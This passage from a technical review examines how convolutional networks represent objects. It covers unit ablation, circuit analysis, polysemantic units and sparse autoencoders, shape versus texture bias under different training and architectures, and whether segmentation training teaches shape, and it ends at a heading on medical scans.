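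These results help to explain an earlier dispute. *Revisiting the Importance of Individual Units in CNNs via Ablation* (2018) recounts a finding that removing units selective for one class did no more damage to overall accuracy than removing others. However, overall accuracy can change little despite a large loss on one class. In the table, removing 20 units left the network barely able to recognise ski resorts but lowered its accuracy over all scenes by less than one point.

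The experiment shows that the network uses these units, but not that it uses them to represent snow or trees. Bau and colleagues chose them for their effect on accuracy, regardless of their labels. A unit that responded to any bright white surface could be labelled "snow" and also be important for recognising ski resorts.

Bau and colleagues also switched on units in a convolutional network that generates pictures of churches. Activating 20 units associated with doors added doors to buildings, in a size and style that suited the location, but almost never in the sky or on a tree. Switching off 20 tree units removed 53% of the tree pixels and revealed plausible walls behind the trees. These units affect objects in the picture more directly than the ski-resort units do, but generating doors may require different knowledge from recognising them.

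### From curves to cars

Another approach is to read the weights that connect units. In *Zoom In*, Chris Olah and colleagues applied this approach to InceptionV1, also known as GoogLeNet. They use the term "circuit" for a group of connected units that together perform a recognisable computation.

Curve detectors are the best-studied example. *Curve Detectors* describes ten units in an early layer, each of which responds most to curves at one orientation and less as the curve rotates away from that orientation. Changes in brightness, colour or texture do not affect them. A summary, *Zoom In: An Introduction to Circuits*, explains how the weights produce this behaviour. Detectors of smaller curves in the previous layer excite a larger detector if they bend the same way along its path, and inhibit it if they bend the opposite way. In *Curve Circuits* (2021), the researchers set a network's weights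 by hand according to this account. Its curve units responded much like the originals across a range of sizes and orientations.

InceptionV1 has one pathway for dog heads that face left and another for heads that face right, and later combines them into a unit that responds to either. Olah (2020) reports in *An Introduction to Circuits in CNNs* that removing a detector for right-facing heads and necks made the network misclassify animals facing right.

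A car unit combines input from units for windows, wheels and car bodies. Its weights depend on position, so windows excite it mainly in the upper part of its receptive field and wheels mainly in the lower part. A BagNet adds up evidence from separate patches and doesn't use this kind of arrangement. The car circuit is direct evidence that a CNN can learn how parts fit together, though a single circuit doesn't show how much the network's decisions depend on arrangement.

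Other evidence suggests that CNNs do not consistently divide objects into parts as people do. To people, an object cut at a natural joint looks more like the original than one cut elsewhere. *Qualitative similarities and differences in visual object representations* tested VGG-16 for the same effect with the index

$$\frac{d_u - d_n}{d_u + d_n}$$

where $d_n$ is the difference in a layer's activity between the whole object and the naturally cut one, and $d_u$ is the same difference for the unnatural cut. The index was positive in the middle layers, as in people, but became negative from about the fourth of the network's five groups of convolutional layers.

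### How selective is a detector?

Crowd workers and circuit researchers often judge a unit by the images that activate it most, which can make it look more selective than it is. Gale and colleagues measured how units in AlexNet responded to 721,536 photographs that the network had classified correctly. Of the 60 photographs that most activated one unit, 59 showed Monarch butterflies. But these were only 5% of the 1,241 Monarch photographs in the collection, and 72 others did not activate the unit at all. Even at the activation threshold that best separated Monarchs from other images, more than 99% of the photographs above the threshold were not of Monarchs. Gale and colleagues conclude that CNNs like AlexNet do not learn object detectors in their hidden layers.

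The 99% figure makes the unit look worse than it is, because only about one photograph in 580 shows a Monarch. A threshold that wrongly passed a tenth of the other photographs would let through about 72,000 of them. Gale and colleagues also report an informedness of 0.82 for the unit. Informedness is the share of Monarchs above the threshold plus the share of other photographs below it, minus 1. A value of 0.82 corresponds to a balanced accuracy of 91%, higher than the 85.6% that Bau and colleagues report for their aeroplane unit. The two groups therefore disagree mainly about how selective a unit must be to count as a detector. The butterfly unit carries a lot of information about Monarchs but could not identify them reliably by itself.

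### Units that respond to unrelated things

Some units are polysemantic, meaning that they respond to several unrelated things. One unit in InceptionV1 responds to cat faces and the fronts of cars. This may be due to superposition, in which a network stores more features than it has units. InceptionV1 seems to use superposition for cars. It forms a unit that responds mainly to cars, then spreads the car feature over units in the next layer that respond mainly to other things, including dogs. Labeling a single unit is then misleading, because a pattern across many units represents the car.

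Sparse autoencoders are designed to recover such patterns. A sparse autoencoder is a separate network that learns to rewrite a layer's activity $\mathbf{a}$ as a sum of features,

$$\mathbf{a} \approx \mathbf{b} + \sum_i f_i \mathbf{d}_i$$

where each $\mathbf{d}_i$ is a fixed pattern across the units, $f_i$ is its strength in the current image, and $\mathbf{b}$ is a constant. There are usually more features than units, but training keeps most of the strengths at zero for any one image.

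*The Missing Curve Detectors of InceptionV1* (2024) applied this method to the early layers of InceptionV1. It found additional curve detectors for orientations that the known units had covered poorly, and split some polysemantic units into features with a more consistent meaning. Studies of single units had therefore missed some of what the network represents. The results concern curves and other simple patterns, so they don't show that the later layers contain clean features for whole objects. Autoencoder features also need the same further test as units, because a clear label doesn't establish that the network uses the feature.

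### Meaning across a whole layer

If a network spreads an object's representation over many units, researchers may learn more from the activity of a whole layer than from single units. Dharmaretnam, Foster and Fyshe (2021), in *Words as a window*, compared CNNs with word embeddings, lists of numbers that represent words and are mostly learned from how words occur together in text. They measured how similar the CNN's activity for each class was to its activity for every other class, and did the same for the word embeddings. They then took two classes, such as cat and truck, and checked whether the image and word similarity patterns matched better when paired correctly than when swapped, a test that guessing would pass half the time.

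The agreement with the word embeddings generally increased towards the later layers of ResNet-50 and Inception-v3, a successor of InceptionV1. It stayed low in another CNN that was trained on randomly shuffled labels, even though that network learned 99.9% of its training images. The agreement therefore depends on learning real classes rather than just fitting labels.

Dharmaretnam and colleagues conclude that CNNs extract "true semantic information". But things whose names appear in similar texts often look alike or occur in similar places. A network that relied on fur and grass would also place cats closer to dogs than to trucks.

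### An outline without a class

Islam, Kowal and colleagues (2021), in *Shape or Texture*, tested separately whether a network's activity reveals where an object is and what it is. They froze the network's weights and trained a small read-out on its feature maps. One version of the read-out labelled each pixel "object" or "background", which requires only the object's outline. The other assigned each pixel a PASCAL VOC class. The table shows the results for ResNet-50 with a read-out of three convolutional layers.

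| Network beneath the read-out | mIoU for outline | mIoU for class |
|---|---|---|
| Random weights, frozen | 58.0 | 6.0 |
| Trained on ImageNet, frozen | 79.8 | 61.6 |
| Trained together with the read-out | 82.2 | 68.1 |

The ImageNet network tends to classify cue-conflict images by texture, but an object's outline can be read from its activity almost as well as from the activity of a network trained for the task. Much of this accuracy does not come from ImageNet training, since the read-out scored 58.0 even when the network had random weights. Labeling every pixel as background would score about 37, because background fills roughly three quarters of the images. ImageNet training added 22 points to the outline score and 56 to the class score.

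Islam and colleagues then attached a simpler, one-layer read-out to each of ResNet-50's five stages.

| Stage | mIoU for outline | mIoU for class |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 44.7 | 4.6 |
| 2 | 52.7 | 6.4 |
| 3 | 59.6 | 10.9 |
| 4 | 70.8 | 33.9 |
| 5 | 70.6 | 50.9 |

At the third stage, the read-out can recover a rough outline of the object but almost nothing about its class. Between the fourth and fifth stages, the class score rises by 17 points while the outline does not improve. Outline and class are therefore separate kinds of information, and a network can encode an object's outline without encoding its class. Edges and contrast may be enough to separate an object from its background, without any knowledge of which outlines belong to horses. Recovering an outline from the network therefore does not show that the network recognises objects by their outlines.

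On photographs repainted with unrelated textures, the network trained on ImageNet scored 45.7 for outline and 8.5 for class, while one trained on Stylized-ImageNet scored 60.3 and 26.4. Islam and colleagues interpret the gaps as evidence that both networks capture shape without linking it to the class. This interpretation is more convincing for the second network, because the first had never seen such images and its outline score was not far above what labeling everything as background would achieve.

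They also estimated how many of ResNet-50's 2,048 final units encode shape, by measuring how similarly units respond to two copies of a photograph with different textures. They assigned 349 units to shape and 692 to texture. After training on Stylized-ImageNet, the estimates were 536 for shape and 477 for texture. The absolute numbers mean little, because the method assigned 276 units to shape even in a BagNet with 9-pixel patches, which cannot detect an object's outline.

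The units also don't divide neatly into shape units and texture units. In the network trained on Stylized-ImageNet, removing the 300 units most associated with shape lowered the class score from 53.7 to 25.8. Removing the 300 most associated with texture lowered it to 27.9, and removing 300 associated with neither lowered it to 30.1.

### Is a dog unit a fur unit?

Neither a high IoU nor a loss of accuracy when a unit is switched off shows whether the unit responds to dogs or to fur. The activations of a fur unit would overlap with many image regions labelled as dogs, so Network Dissection would classify it as a dog detector if the labels included no closer match. Switching it off would also make the network worse at recognising dogs.

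Instead of fur, the unit might respond to a muzzle or an ear, especially since Burgert and colleagues found that CNNs are particularly sensitive to local shape. The size of the image region that influences a unit is consistent with either possibility. In 2014, Zhou and colleagues measured this region by covering small squares of an image and recording which ones changed the unit's response. In the last pooling layer of their scene network, the region was about 72 pixels wide on average, compared with a theoretical receptive field of 195 pixels. A region of that size could contain a patch of fur, a dog's head or, if the dog is small in the picture, the whole animal.

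A unit can come to match a different concept when its network is retrained. Zhou, Bau and colleagues (2017), in *Interpreting Deep Visual Representations via Network Dissection*, took an AlexNet trained on ImageNet and trained it further to recognise scenes. One unit's label changed from white dogs to "white", then "crystalline", and finally waterfalls. In all, 117 of the layer's 256 units changed label. Zhou and colleagues sorted these changes by what the old and new concepts had in common.

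| What the old and new concepts shared | Units |
|---|---|
| Similar shape | 47 |
| Similar texture | 31 |
| Similar colour | 18 |
| Similar type of object | 13 |
| No clear pattern | 8 |

The waterfall unit may have responded to white, textured surfaces even before retraining, with "dog" as the nearest label in the first set of images. But retraining changes the weights, so the unit could have first responded to something more specific to dogs. Shape was the most common link, which suggests that texture does not explain most of the units.

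Adversarial examples show that an object unit can respond when the object is absent. Bau and colleagues made tiny changes to a photograph of a ski resort so that their network labelled it "bedroom". The changes made the units for snow and trees less active, and activated units for beds and sofas where there were no beds or sofas. The label "bed" therefore describes what a unit responds to in ordinary photographs, but the unit does not reliably track whether a bed is present, which a semantic representation would have to do.

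To find out what a dog unit responds to, researchers would have to vary the possible cues separately, using pictures of furless dogs and of fur alone. Researchers have come closer to this standard with curve detectors. They tested the units on artificial curves and traced their responses to specific weights, so the evidence that units represent curves is stronger than the evidence that they represent dogs.

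## Does the reliance on texture come from the architecture, the data or the training?

Convolution may contribute to CNNs' preference for texture, because each filter covers only a few pixels at a time. The architecture is unlikely to be the only cause, though, because an ordinary ResNet-50 learned to rely on shape when it was trained on the repainted photographs in Stylized-ImageNet. This result does not show what in normal training produces the preference for texture.

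### Learning shape when the labels reward it

In *The Origins and Prevalence of Texture Bias in Convolutional Neural Networks*, Hermann, Chen and Kornblith (2019) tested whether CNNs learn texture more easily than shape. They trained AlexNet and ResNet-50 from scratch on images whose shape and texture indicated different classes, using shape labels for some networks and texture labels for others. Some of the images were Navon figures, in which a large letter (the shape) is made up of small copies of a different letter (the texture).

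Navon figures, which are large letters made of small ones, allow a fair comparison of shape and texture because the two cues differ only in size. Both networks learned to name the large letter at least as accurately as the small ones, and AlexNet needed less data and training time to do so. But a BagNet with 17-pixel patches learned texture more easily than shape. A very small receptive field therefore favours texture, but ordinary CNNs have much larger ones.

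This led Hermann and colleagues to suspect ImageNet and the way networks train on it. For example, ImageNet contains many dog breeds with similar outlines, and a network may need surface detail to tell them apart.

### Crops, colour and noise

Standard training cuts a random piece from each photograph, covering 8% to 100% of its area, and enlarges the piece to full size. A small piece of a cat contains fur but little of the outline. When Hermann and colleagues used a fixed central crop instead, shape bias rose by 4.6 to 9.3 percentage points in all four networks they tested. ResNet-50's shape bias rose from 19.5% to 28.4%, but its ImageNet accuracy fell from 76.6% to 70.7%.

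Cropping may also explain why two measurements of AlexNet's shape bias differ. Geirhos and colleagues first reported 42.9%, but later measured 25.3% for a version trained on random crops. The two versions also used different software.

Altering the appearance of half the training images had a similar effect. Random noise raised ResNet-50's shape bias to 30.7%, colour distortion to 25.8% and blur to 25.2%. Rotating the images made no difference. The effects added up when Hermann and colleagues combined the changes. In the table, each row keeps the changes from the rows above, and the last column gives accuracy on hand-drawn sketches of the ImageNet classes.

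| Training of ResNet-50 | Shape bias | Answers matching shape | Answers matching texture | ImageNet accuracy | Sketch accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Standard | 19.5% | 11.7% | 48.4% | 76.6% | 22.4% |
| Colour distortion | 25.8% | 15.3% | 44.2% | 76.9% | 28.1% |
| Blur | 30.7% | 17.2% | 38.8% | 76.8% | 29.0% |
| Noise | 36.1% | 20.1% | 35.5% | 75.9% | 29.8% |
| Crops of at least 64% of the image | 48.7% | 29.1% | 30.7% | 73.5% | 30.9% |
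| Alterations to 75% of images | 55.2% | 33.3% | 27.1% | 72.0% | 30.4% |
| Training three times as long | 62.2% | 38.3% | 23.3% | 71.1% | 30.5% |

The same architecture, trained on the same photographs, thus went from a clear preference for texture to a preference for shape. Part of the rise in shape bias comes from weaker use of texture. If only the texture answers had changed, shape bias would have reached 11.7 / (11.7 + 23.3), or about 33%. The other 29 percentage points come from the larger number of shape answers, but these do not prove that the network got better at recognising shapes. When a picture has two conflicting cues, the network can give more shape answers just because texture influences it less.

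The sketches have no photographic texture, so they help distinguish between the two explanations. Colour distortion alone raised sketch accuracy by almost six points, which suggests a real improvement, although some of it may come from practice with unusual colours. The last two changes raised shape bias from 48.7% to 62.2% without improving sketch accuracy, so that part of the increase probably reflects weaker use of texture.

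### Training without class labels

Hermann and colleagues took networks trained on several tasks that need no class labels, froze their convolutional layers and trained a classifier on top. The rotation task trains a network to predict how far an image has been turned. SimCLR trains a network to match differently altered copies of the same photograph, and BigBiGAN trains one alongside an image generator.

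| Training task for ResNet-50 | Shape bias | Answers matching shape | Answers matching texture |
|---|---|---|---|
| Class labels | 21.9% | 13.5% | 48.2% |
| Exemplar (an earlier matching task) | 14.4% | 7.5% | 44.7% |
| BigBiGAN | 31.9% | 17.7% | 37.7% |
| Rotation | 32.3% | 14.2% | 29.8% |
| SimCLR | 37.0% | 17.3% | 29.4% |
| Class labels, with SimCLR's image alterations | 40.4% | 23.1% | 34.0% |

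The rotation network's shape bias was ten points higher than that of the network trained on class labels, almost entirely because it gave the texture answer less often. SimCLR had the highest shape bias of the tasks without labels, but ordinary training with the same image alterations produced an even higher one. The alterations therefore seem to matter more than the task.

### Shape information that does not reach the answer

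Networks that classify images by texture still carry information about shape. Hermann and colleagues trained linear probes on the activations of ImageNet-trained networks to classify the shape or the texture of cue-conflict images. Chance accuracy was 6.25%.

In AlexNet's convolutional layers, the probes recovered shape with 77.9% accuracy and texture with 65.6%. Just before ResNet-50's final pooling step, they recovered shape with 66.2% accuracy and texture with 80.9%, yet only 15.7% of the network's own classifications matched the shape. Shape became harder to decode in the layers that follow. In AlexNet, these layers are fully connected, not convolutional, and much of the loss therefore happens after the convolutional layers.

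Some of this information may not come from training. *What shapes feature representations?* found that probes on the last convolutional layer of an untrained AlexNet could identify both the large and the small letters in Navon figures with over 60% accuracy, compared with 4.3% for guessing.

### Why an easier cue crowds out another

In *What shapes feature representations?*, Hermann and Lampinen trained networks on artificial images in which two properties each identified the class perfectly. After training, one property was always much easier to decode than the other, which was sometimes harder to decode than it had been before training. Colour was easier to decode than shape, and shape was easier than texture, which matched the order probes found in the untrained network. Networks trained on ImageNet usually favour texture over shape, so CNNs do not seem to have a fixed preference for texture.

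The way training corrects errors helps explain the competition between cues. With a softmax output and the usual cross-entropy loss, the push to raise the correct class's score is proportional to 1 − *p*, where *p* is the probability the network gives to that class. If an easy cue raises *p* from 0.5 to 0.99, the push falls from 0.5 to 0.01, so training does little to develop a second cue.

A network can rely more on an easy cue even when a harder one is more reliable. Hermann and Lampinen trained a small network without convolutions on strings of ones and zeros. A simple feature agreed with the label 80% of the time, while one that required combining several digits agreed 90%. The network relied more on the simple feature.

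In *On the Foundations of Shortcut Learning*, Hermann, Mobahi and colleagues (2023) define a feature's availability as how easily a network can extract it. They tested its effect with images that each contained a circle and a square at random positions. Each object's colour predicted the label, and they varied the objects' sizes. When the two colours were equally reliable, a ResNet-18 relied more on the larger object, and this preference grew with the difference in size. When the difference was large enough, the network favoured the larger object even if that object's colour predicted the label less reliably.

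They also derived a rule for a simplified network with two layers. If $a_i$ is the strength of feature *i* in the input and $\mu_i$ measures how well it predicts the label, the network relies more on feature 1 than on feature 2 when

$$a_1\mu_1 > a_2\mu_2$$

A feature that is right 90% of the time has a $\mu$ of 1.28, and one that is right 70% of the time has a $\mu$ of 0.52. If the less reliable feature is four times as strong, the product of its strength and $\mu$ is about 2.1, compared with 1.28 for the other, so the network relies on it more. The proof depends on several approximations and does not cover deep CNNs, but it agrees with the experiment.

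The availability of texture would also explain why cropping affects how much networks rely on it. Fur covers most of a cat, so nearly every crop includes some, whereas only a large crop includes the whole outline.

The order in which a network learns features also contributes. *Learned feature representations are biased by complexity, learning order, position, and more* (2024) found that easy features normally account for more of a network's activity than hard ones. The gap disappeared when the researchers trained the network on the hard feature first and counted all the ways it might encode that feature.

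### Wider filters and changes to pooling

Large filters combine information from distant parts of an image in fewer layers. *Scaling Up Your Kernels to 31x31* (2022) introduced RepLKNet, a CNN with filters up to 31 positions wide, and found that it had a much higher shape bias than CNNs with small filters. A version of RepLKNet with three-by-three filters had about the same shape bias as an ordinary ResNet-152. This is good evidence that filter size affects shape bias, because the overall design stayed the same.

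Factors other than filter size also matter. *CAM Back Again* (2024) compared three recent CNNs and found no simple relationship between shape bias and the area that actually influences a unit. *Scaling Up Your Kernels* (2024) reports that UniRepLKNet, another design with large filters, makes 20% more decisions by shape than RepLKNet.

Sawada, Iwata and Okuda (2026), in *Quantifying and Inducing Shape Bias in CNNs via Max-Pool Dilation*, tried a change that takes less computation. They spread out the positions that max-pooling compares, so that a three-by-three window spans a five-by-five area. They kept the convolutional weights of a trained ResNeXt-50, a relative of ResNet-50, and retrained only the final classifier for each of six small image collections.

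| Image collection | Standard pooling | Dilated pooling |
|---|---|---|
| Silhouettes | 92.9% | 93.4% |
| Traffic signs | 84.7% | 86.4% |
| Sketches | 54.5% | 53.6% |
| Anime faces | 70.8% | 69.2% |
| Textures | 46.6% | 42.9% |
| Dog breeds | 71.5% | 58.7% |

Sawada and colleagues interpret the results as a shift towards shape, but the evidence is weak. The modified network recognised only about seven more of 1,400 silhouettes, while its accuracy on dog breeds fell by almost 13 points. This is consistent with the network getting worse at using texture without getting much better at using shape. A standard ResNeXt-50 also has only one max-pooling layer, near the input, so the change widens later receptive fields by just four pixels. That seems unlikely to help a network recognise a whole outline. Sawada and colleagues did not test the network on cue-conflict images.

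### Keeping only the strongest responses

Li, Li and colleagues (2023), in *Emergence of Shape Bias in Convolutional Neural Networks through Activation Sparsity*, kept only the strongest responses in each feature map and set the rest to zero. Adding this step to an already trained AlexNet or VGG-16 raised shape bias to about the level of the best vision transformers in their comparison. The weights did not change, so the step must have changed the balance between features the networks already had. In line with this, images reconstructed from the weak responses alone showed mostly local texture.

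Li and colleagues found more direct evidence of improvement when they trained ResNet-18s with the sparsity step in place, using two sets of ten ImageNet classes, and tested them on repainted photographs. Accuracy rose from 49.3% to 55.4% on one set and from 52.4% to 59.7% on the other, with no loss on ordinary photographs. These are absolute scores, so they cannot rise merely because a weaker response to texture changes a ratio. But the gain could come from local contours, since this kind of sparsity improved scores little or not at all on the visual anagrams of Doshi and colleagues.

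### Are vision transformers different?

Vision transformers use attention to pass information between image patches, which lets them link distant parts of an image directly. Early comparisons found that they had a higher shape bias than CNNs. *Intriguing Properties of Vision Transformers* (2021) reported this for a transformer and a ResNet-50 of almost equal size, and *Are Convolutional Neural Networks or Transformers more like human vision?* (2021) reached the same conclusion. However, transformers usually train with heavy image alterations, which also raise shape bias in CNNs.

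Better training and newer designs have narrowed the gap. When Burgert and colleagues disrupted local shape, a vision transformer kept 64% of its accuracy, about as much as a ResNet-50 with modern training. Two other transformers, DeiT and Swin, kept 73% and 71%. These models differ in both design and training, and Burgert and colleagues say that researchers have yet to separate the effects of the two systematically.

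*A ConvNet for the 2020s* (2022) introduced ConvNeXt, made by gradually changing a standard CNN to resemble a transformer while keeping it fully convolutional. Heinert, Gottwald and colleagues (2025) measured a cue-conflict shape bias of 34.8% for a large ConvNeXt, compared with 18.1% for ResNet-101, in *Shape Bias and Robustness Evaluation via Cue Decomposition for Image Classification*.

They also tested each cue separately, smoothing surfaces while preserving edges to isolate shape, and filling irregular cells with random pieces of the same image to isolate texture. ConvNeXt recognised 83.8% of the smoothed images, compared with 32.6% for ResNet-101, and 96.9% of the shuffled ones, compared with 84.8%. Its higher shape bias therefore goes with better use of edges and contours rather than weaker use of texture. The two networks differ in size, training and design, so this comparison does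 not show which difference was responsible.

Doshi and colleagues examined what attention contributes to recognising visual anagrams in DINOv2, a vision transformer that learns without labels. The model recognises both pictures in 61.1% of pairs. The score dropped sharply when they restricted a middle layer so that each patch could use only information from patches one or two steps away. Restricting the layer to more distant patches instead made little difference.

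The same restriction had less effect on a transformer trained on class labels, which does much worse on the anagrams. Both networks can combine information from across the whole image, but the one trained on class labels did not learn to depend on it.

### Captions, scale and image generators

Training on captions instead of class labels raises shape bias in both convolutional networks and transformers. *ConvNet vs Transformer, Supervised vs CLIP* (2023) found this by comparing ConvNeXt, a convolutional network, with vision transformers. The transformers had a clearly higher shape bias when both were trained on class labels, but the difference was marginal when both were trained on captions, as in CLIP. Heinert and colleagues add that models combining an image network with text tend to be more shape-biased than the image network alone.

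The highest score for a CLIP transformer in the 2023 comparison was 46.4%. The paper contrasts this with a reported 87% for a vision transformer with 22 billion parameters, and suggests that size may matter. The two models were also trained on different data, so size alone may not explain the gap.

Generative classifiers score higher still. They add noise to an image, have a text-to-image model remove it given each possible class name, and choose the name that gives the best result. *Intriguing Properties of Generative Classifiers* (Jaini, Clark and Geirhos, 2023) reported a shape bias of 99% for Imagen, Google's image generator. Training to remove noise may be part of the reason, since noise was also the most effective single alteration in the ResNet-50 experiments. Shape bias is only a ratio, so even a score of 99% does not measure how well a model recognises shapes.

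### What convolution itself contributes

In the most direct test, Hermann and colleagues replaced every convolutional layer of a ResNet-50 with attention and left the rest of the network unchanged. After the same training, the attention version had a shape bias of 20.2% and the original network 23.2%. The preference for texture therefore does not come from the convolution operation itself. However, the attention layers covered only small neighbourhoods, so both networks processed images locally.

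Local processing seems to have an effect. BagNets learn texture more easily than shape, and RepLKNet loses its advantage when its filters shrink. Small filters make global shape harder for a CNN to learn, because information has to pass through many layers before the network can relate distant parts of an image. But they don't force the network to prefer texture over local contours. Changes to training alone moved the shape bias of an ordinary ResNet-50 by more than 40 points.

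Training also seems to matter more than architecture for whether a model uses global arrangement. On the visual anagrams, scores differed far more between SigLIP, which learns from images and text, and a transformer of the same size trained on class labels than between that transformer and a ResNet-50. But the highest scorers in the comparison by Doshi and colleagues were all transformers, so it is unclear whether the same training would help a CNN as much.

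## Does training a network to label every pixel teach it the shape of objects?

The features a CNN relies on depend heavily on its training, so a task that requires outlines might teach it shape. Semantic segmentation seems to be such a task. A good segmentation network can mark a horse down to its legs, with the mask ending at the animal's edge. But an accurate mask alone doesn't show that the network has learned what horses look like as a whole.

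But a mask can follow an object's outline even if the network never used that outline. If the network labels each patch separately and labels every patch of horse hair "horse", the mask will end at the horse's edge because the hair ends there.

### What the per-pixel loss rewards

For every pixel, a segmentation network gives each class a probability. The usual training error, or loss, for an image *x* is the cross-entropy

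$$L = -\sum_i \log p(y_i \mid x)$$

where $y_i$ is the correct class of pixel *i*. *Weakly Supervised Segmentation as Semantic-Based Regularization* (2026) derives this formula from the probability that the whole mask is correct. If the pixels' labels are independent of one another once the image is known, that probability is the product of the separate probabilities, and taking the logarithm turns the product into a sum. *Stochastic Segmentation Networks* (2020) objects that in segmentation the labels of different pixels are clearly correlated.

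Suppose a network labeling an image of a horse gives the correct class a probability of 0.9 at 9,900 pixels and 0.1 at the other 100. The loss is 9,900 × 0.105 + 100 × 2.303, or about 1,270. The loss is the same whether those 100 pixels are scattered over the image or make up one of the horse's legs, even though only the second mask is missing a leg.

No term in the standard loss compares one pixel's prediction with its neighbour's. *Adaptive Affinity Fields for Semantic Segmentation* (2018) points out that the network therefore has to learn relationships between pixels through its growing receptive fields, and proposes adding a term that covers whole neighbourhoods. A network can still learn shape with the standard loss, because each prediction can depend on everything in the receptive field and a mask without errors has the right outline. But the loss would be the same if the network produced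 that mask from texture.

Shelhamer and colleagues showed that training on a whole image is equivalent to training on a batch of overlapping patches, one for each output unit. The size of the patches therefore affects how much shape a network could use. They also trained shortened versions of their VGG-16-based network. The receptive fields of these versions can be calculated from the formula for stacked filters.

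| Where the network ends | Receptive field | mIoU on PASCAL VOC |
|---|---|---|
| Third pooling layer | 44 pixels | 9.2 |
| Fourth pooling layer | 100 pixels | 22.4 |
| Fifth pooling layer | 212 pixels | 50.0 |
| Full network | 404 pixels | 63.6 |

The low scores for small patches are evidence against the simplest version of the texture account, in which the network needs only a patch of hair. However, the shortened networks also have fewer layers, and a larger patch adds context as well as shape.

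The full network produces scores only every 32 pixels, so its masks are coarse. Shelhamer and colleagues refined them by adding connections from the fourth and third pooling layers, which have finer grids. The mIoU rose only to 65.5, but the masks became visibly more detailed. Those two layers classify objects poorly by themselves, but they can help locate boundaries. Other systems sharpened their masks in a separate step, for example with a random field, which tends to give nearby pixels of similar colour the same label. A crisp outline may therefore come from edges in the photograph rather than from anything the network has learned about the shape of a horse.

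A network can also do much of the segmentation task with features learned from classification alone. Shelhamer and colleagues froze the features that VGG-16 had learned by classifying ImageNet photographs and trained only the output layer on masks. This network reached an mIoU of 46.6, which was 73% of its score when all layers were trained on masks. VGG-16 reached this score even though it had the lowest shape bias of the four CNNs that Geirhos and colleagues tested. Islam and colleagues likewise used read-outs to recover both outlines and classes from a frozen classifier.

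### Polygons with a choice of cues

To find out when segmentation training does teach shape, Zhang and Mazurowski built images in which they controlled every cue. They trained U-Nets, which are common segmentation CNNs. A U-Net shrinks the image in stages and then enlarges it, with links that carry fine detail from the shrinking stages to the enlarging ones. Each image contained one or two polygons, 100 to 150 pixels wide and high, on a textured background. The network had to mark the target polygon, which had the same shape in every training image.

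In the basic version, a second polygon had a random shape and all textures were random, so only its shape identified the target. Other versions added one or both of two further cues:

- **Texture:** the target's textures came from a set of five that appeared nowhere else in the images.
- **Singularity:** the target was the only polygon in the image.

Zhang and Mazurowski then tested each network on images with all the cues and on three altered sets. The first removed every cue except shape, using textures from a different collection. The second rotated or flipped the images. The third cut them into a four-by-four grid and shuffled the tiles. By their definition, a rotated polygon has a different shape, so a network that relies on shape should leave it unmarked and get a low score. The table gives the IoU on each set and their summary measure, the Shape Bias Index.

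| Cues in training | All cues present | Only shape left | Rotated or flipped | Tiles shuffled | Shape Bias Index |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Shape | 0.993 | 0.967 | 0.033 | 0.146 | 4.490 |
| Shape and texture | 0.990 | 0.288 | 0.900 | 0.641 | 1.238 |
| Shape and singularity | 0.993 | 0.589 | 0.897 | 0.434 | 1.902 |
| All three | 0.999 | 0.398 | 0.976 | 0.812 | 1.222 |

The first row shows that a CNN with an ordinary per-pixel loss can learn an outline. It marked the target almost perfectly in textures that were not in its training images, and it left the same polygon unmarked when it was rotated. The network in the second row showed the opposite pattern. Every training image contained the same outline, but the network's IoU fell to 0.288 on new textures and was still 0.900 after rotation.

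The network in the third row seems to have learned to mark any polygon of about the right size, so its IoU of 0.589 probably isn't a partial success. Zhang and Mazurowski noticed that it generally marked both polygons when there were two. If the polygons have equal areas, marking both gives an IoU of 0.5, because half of the marked area is correct.

Texture is the easier cue in this task. When five textures belong only to the target, a pixel's immediate surroundings reveal its label. To label the middle of the polygon from its outline, the network has to use information from edges 50 pixels or more away. Both rules fit the training images perfectly, so the per-pixel loss does not favour the harder one. This agrees with the work of Hermann and colleagues on cues that are easy to extract. But classifiers trained on their Navon figures learned shape at least as well as texture, so having to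 label every pixel may itself favour texture.

The results were similar for polygons made of several differently textured parts. A network trained on shape alone scored 0.933 when the other cues changed, and one that could also use texture scored 0.254. Zhang and Mazurowski also gave some targets a fixed arrangement of parts, which they call structure and do not count as shape. A network trained with this cue fell to 0.474 when only shape was left and to 0.589 under rotation, so it seems to have used both the arrangement and the outline to some extent.

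### Calculating the Shape Bias Index

The Shape Bias Index differs from the shape bias of Geirhos and colleagues, which counts answers to pictures with conflicting cues. It compares how much a network loses when its images change in different ways. For each altered set, the relative drop is

$$d = 1 - \frac{\text{IoU on the altered images}}{\text{IoU with all cues present}}$$

Zhang and Mazurowski pass the three drops through a softmax, add the results for the two changes to shape and divide by the result for the change to the other cues. The softmax divides all three numbers by the same total, which cancels, so

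$$\text{SBI} = \frac{e^{d_{\text{rotated}}} + e^{d_{\text{shuffled}}}}{e^{d_{\text{only shape}}}}$$

For the network trained with shape and texture, the drop is 1 − 0.288/0.990 = 0.709 when only shape is left, 1 − 0.900/0.990 = 0.091 under rotation and 1 − 0.641/0.990 = 0.353 under shuffling. The index is then

$$\frac{e^{0.091} + e^{0.353}}{e^{0.709}} = \frac{1.095 + 1.423}{2.032} \approx 1.24$$

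which matches the published 1.238 up to rounding.

The index has two terms in its numerator and one in its denominator, so a network that loses equally from all three changes has an index of 2. Zhang and Mazurowski, however, interpret values above 1 as greater sensitivity to shape than to other cues. If no change improves performance, the index can range from 2/*e*, about 0.74, to 2*e*, about 5.44. The published index for the network trained on shape alone is 4.490, but the published IoUs give about 4.85. This difference doesn't change the ranking.

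The neutral value matters more for the network trained with singularity. Its index of 1.902 suggests that it relied almost equally on shape and the other cue, although it seems to have been largely insensitive to which polygon it marked. The mismatch arises because shuffling breaks a lone polygon into several pieces, which destroys the singularity cue along with the outline, and the index counts the whole loss as sensitivity to shape.

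### How general is the shape that a network learns?

The network that scored 0.033 on rotated images had learned an outline in one orientation, since nothing in its training showed that rotating an object leaves its shape unchanged. When Zhang and Mazurowski stretched and bent the test polygons, performance also fell steeply for networks trained on identical outlines, while networks trained on varied outlines did better. A walking horse changes its outline with every step, so a network would need to learn a range of outlines to recognise horses by shape.

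The receptive field also limits what a network can learn. Zhang and Mazurowski compared two U-Nets with receptive fields of 140 and 210 pixels, training them on the shape-only images at 11 sizes from 160 to 480 pixels. The second network had the same number of weights, but its filters covered positions further apart. It had the higher Shape Bias Index at every size. The index dropped suddenly once the images were larger than about 380 pixels for the first network and 420 for the second. They attribute this to the polygons becoming larger than the receptive field. The thresholds fit that explanation only loosely, because the second network's field is 50% wider but its threshold is only about 10% higher.

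### Breast scans, fish and lungs

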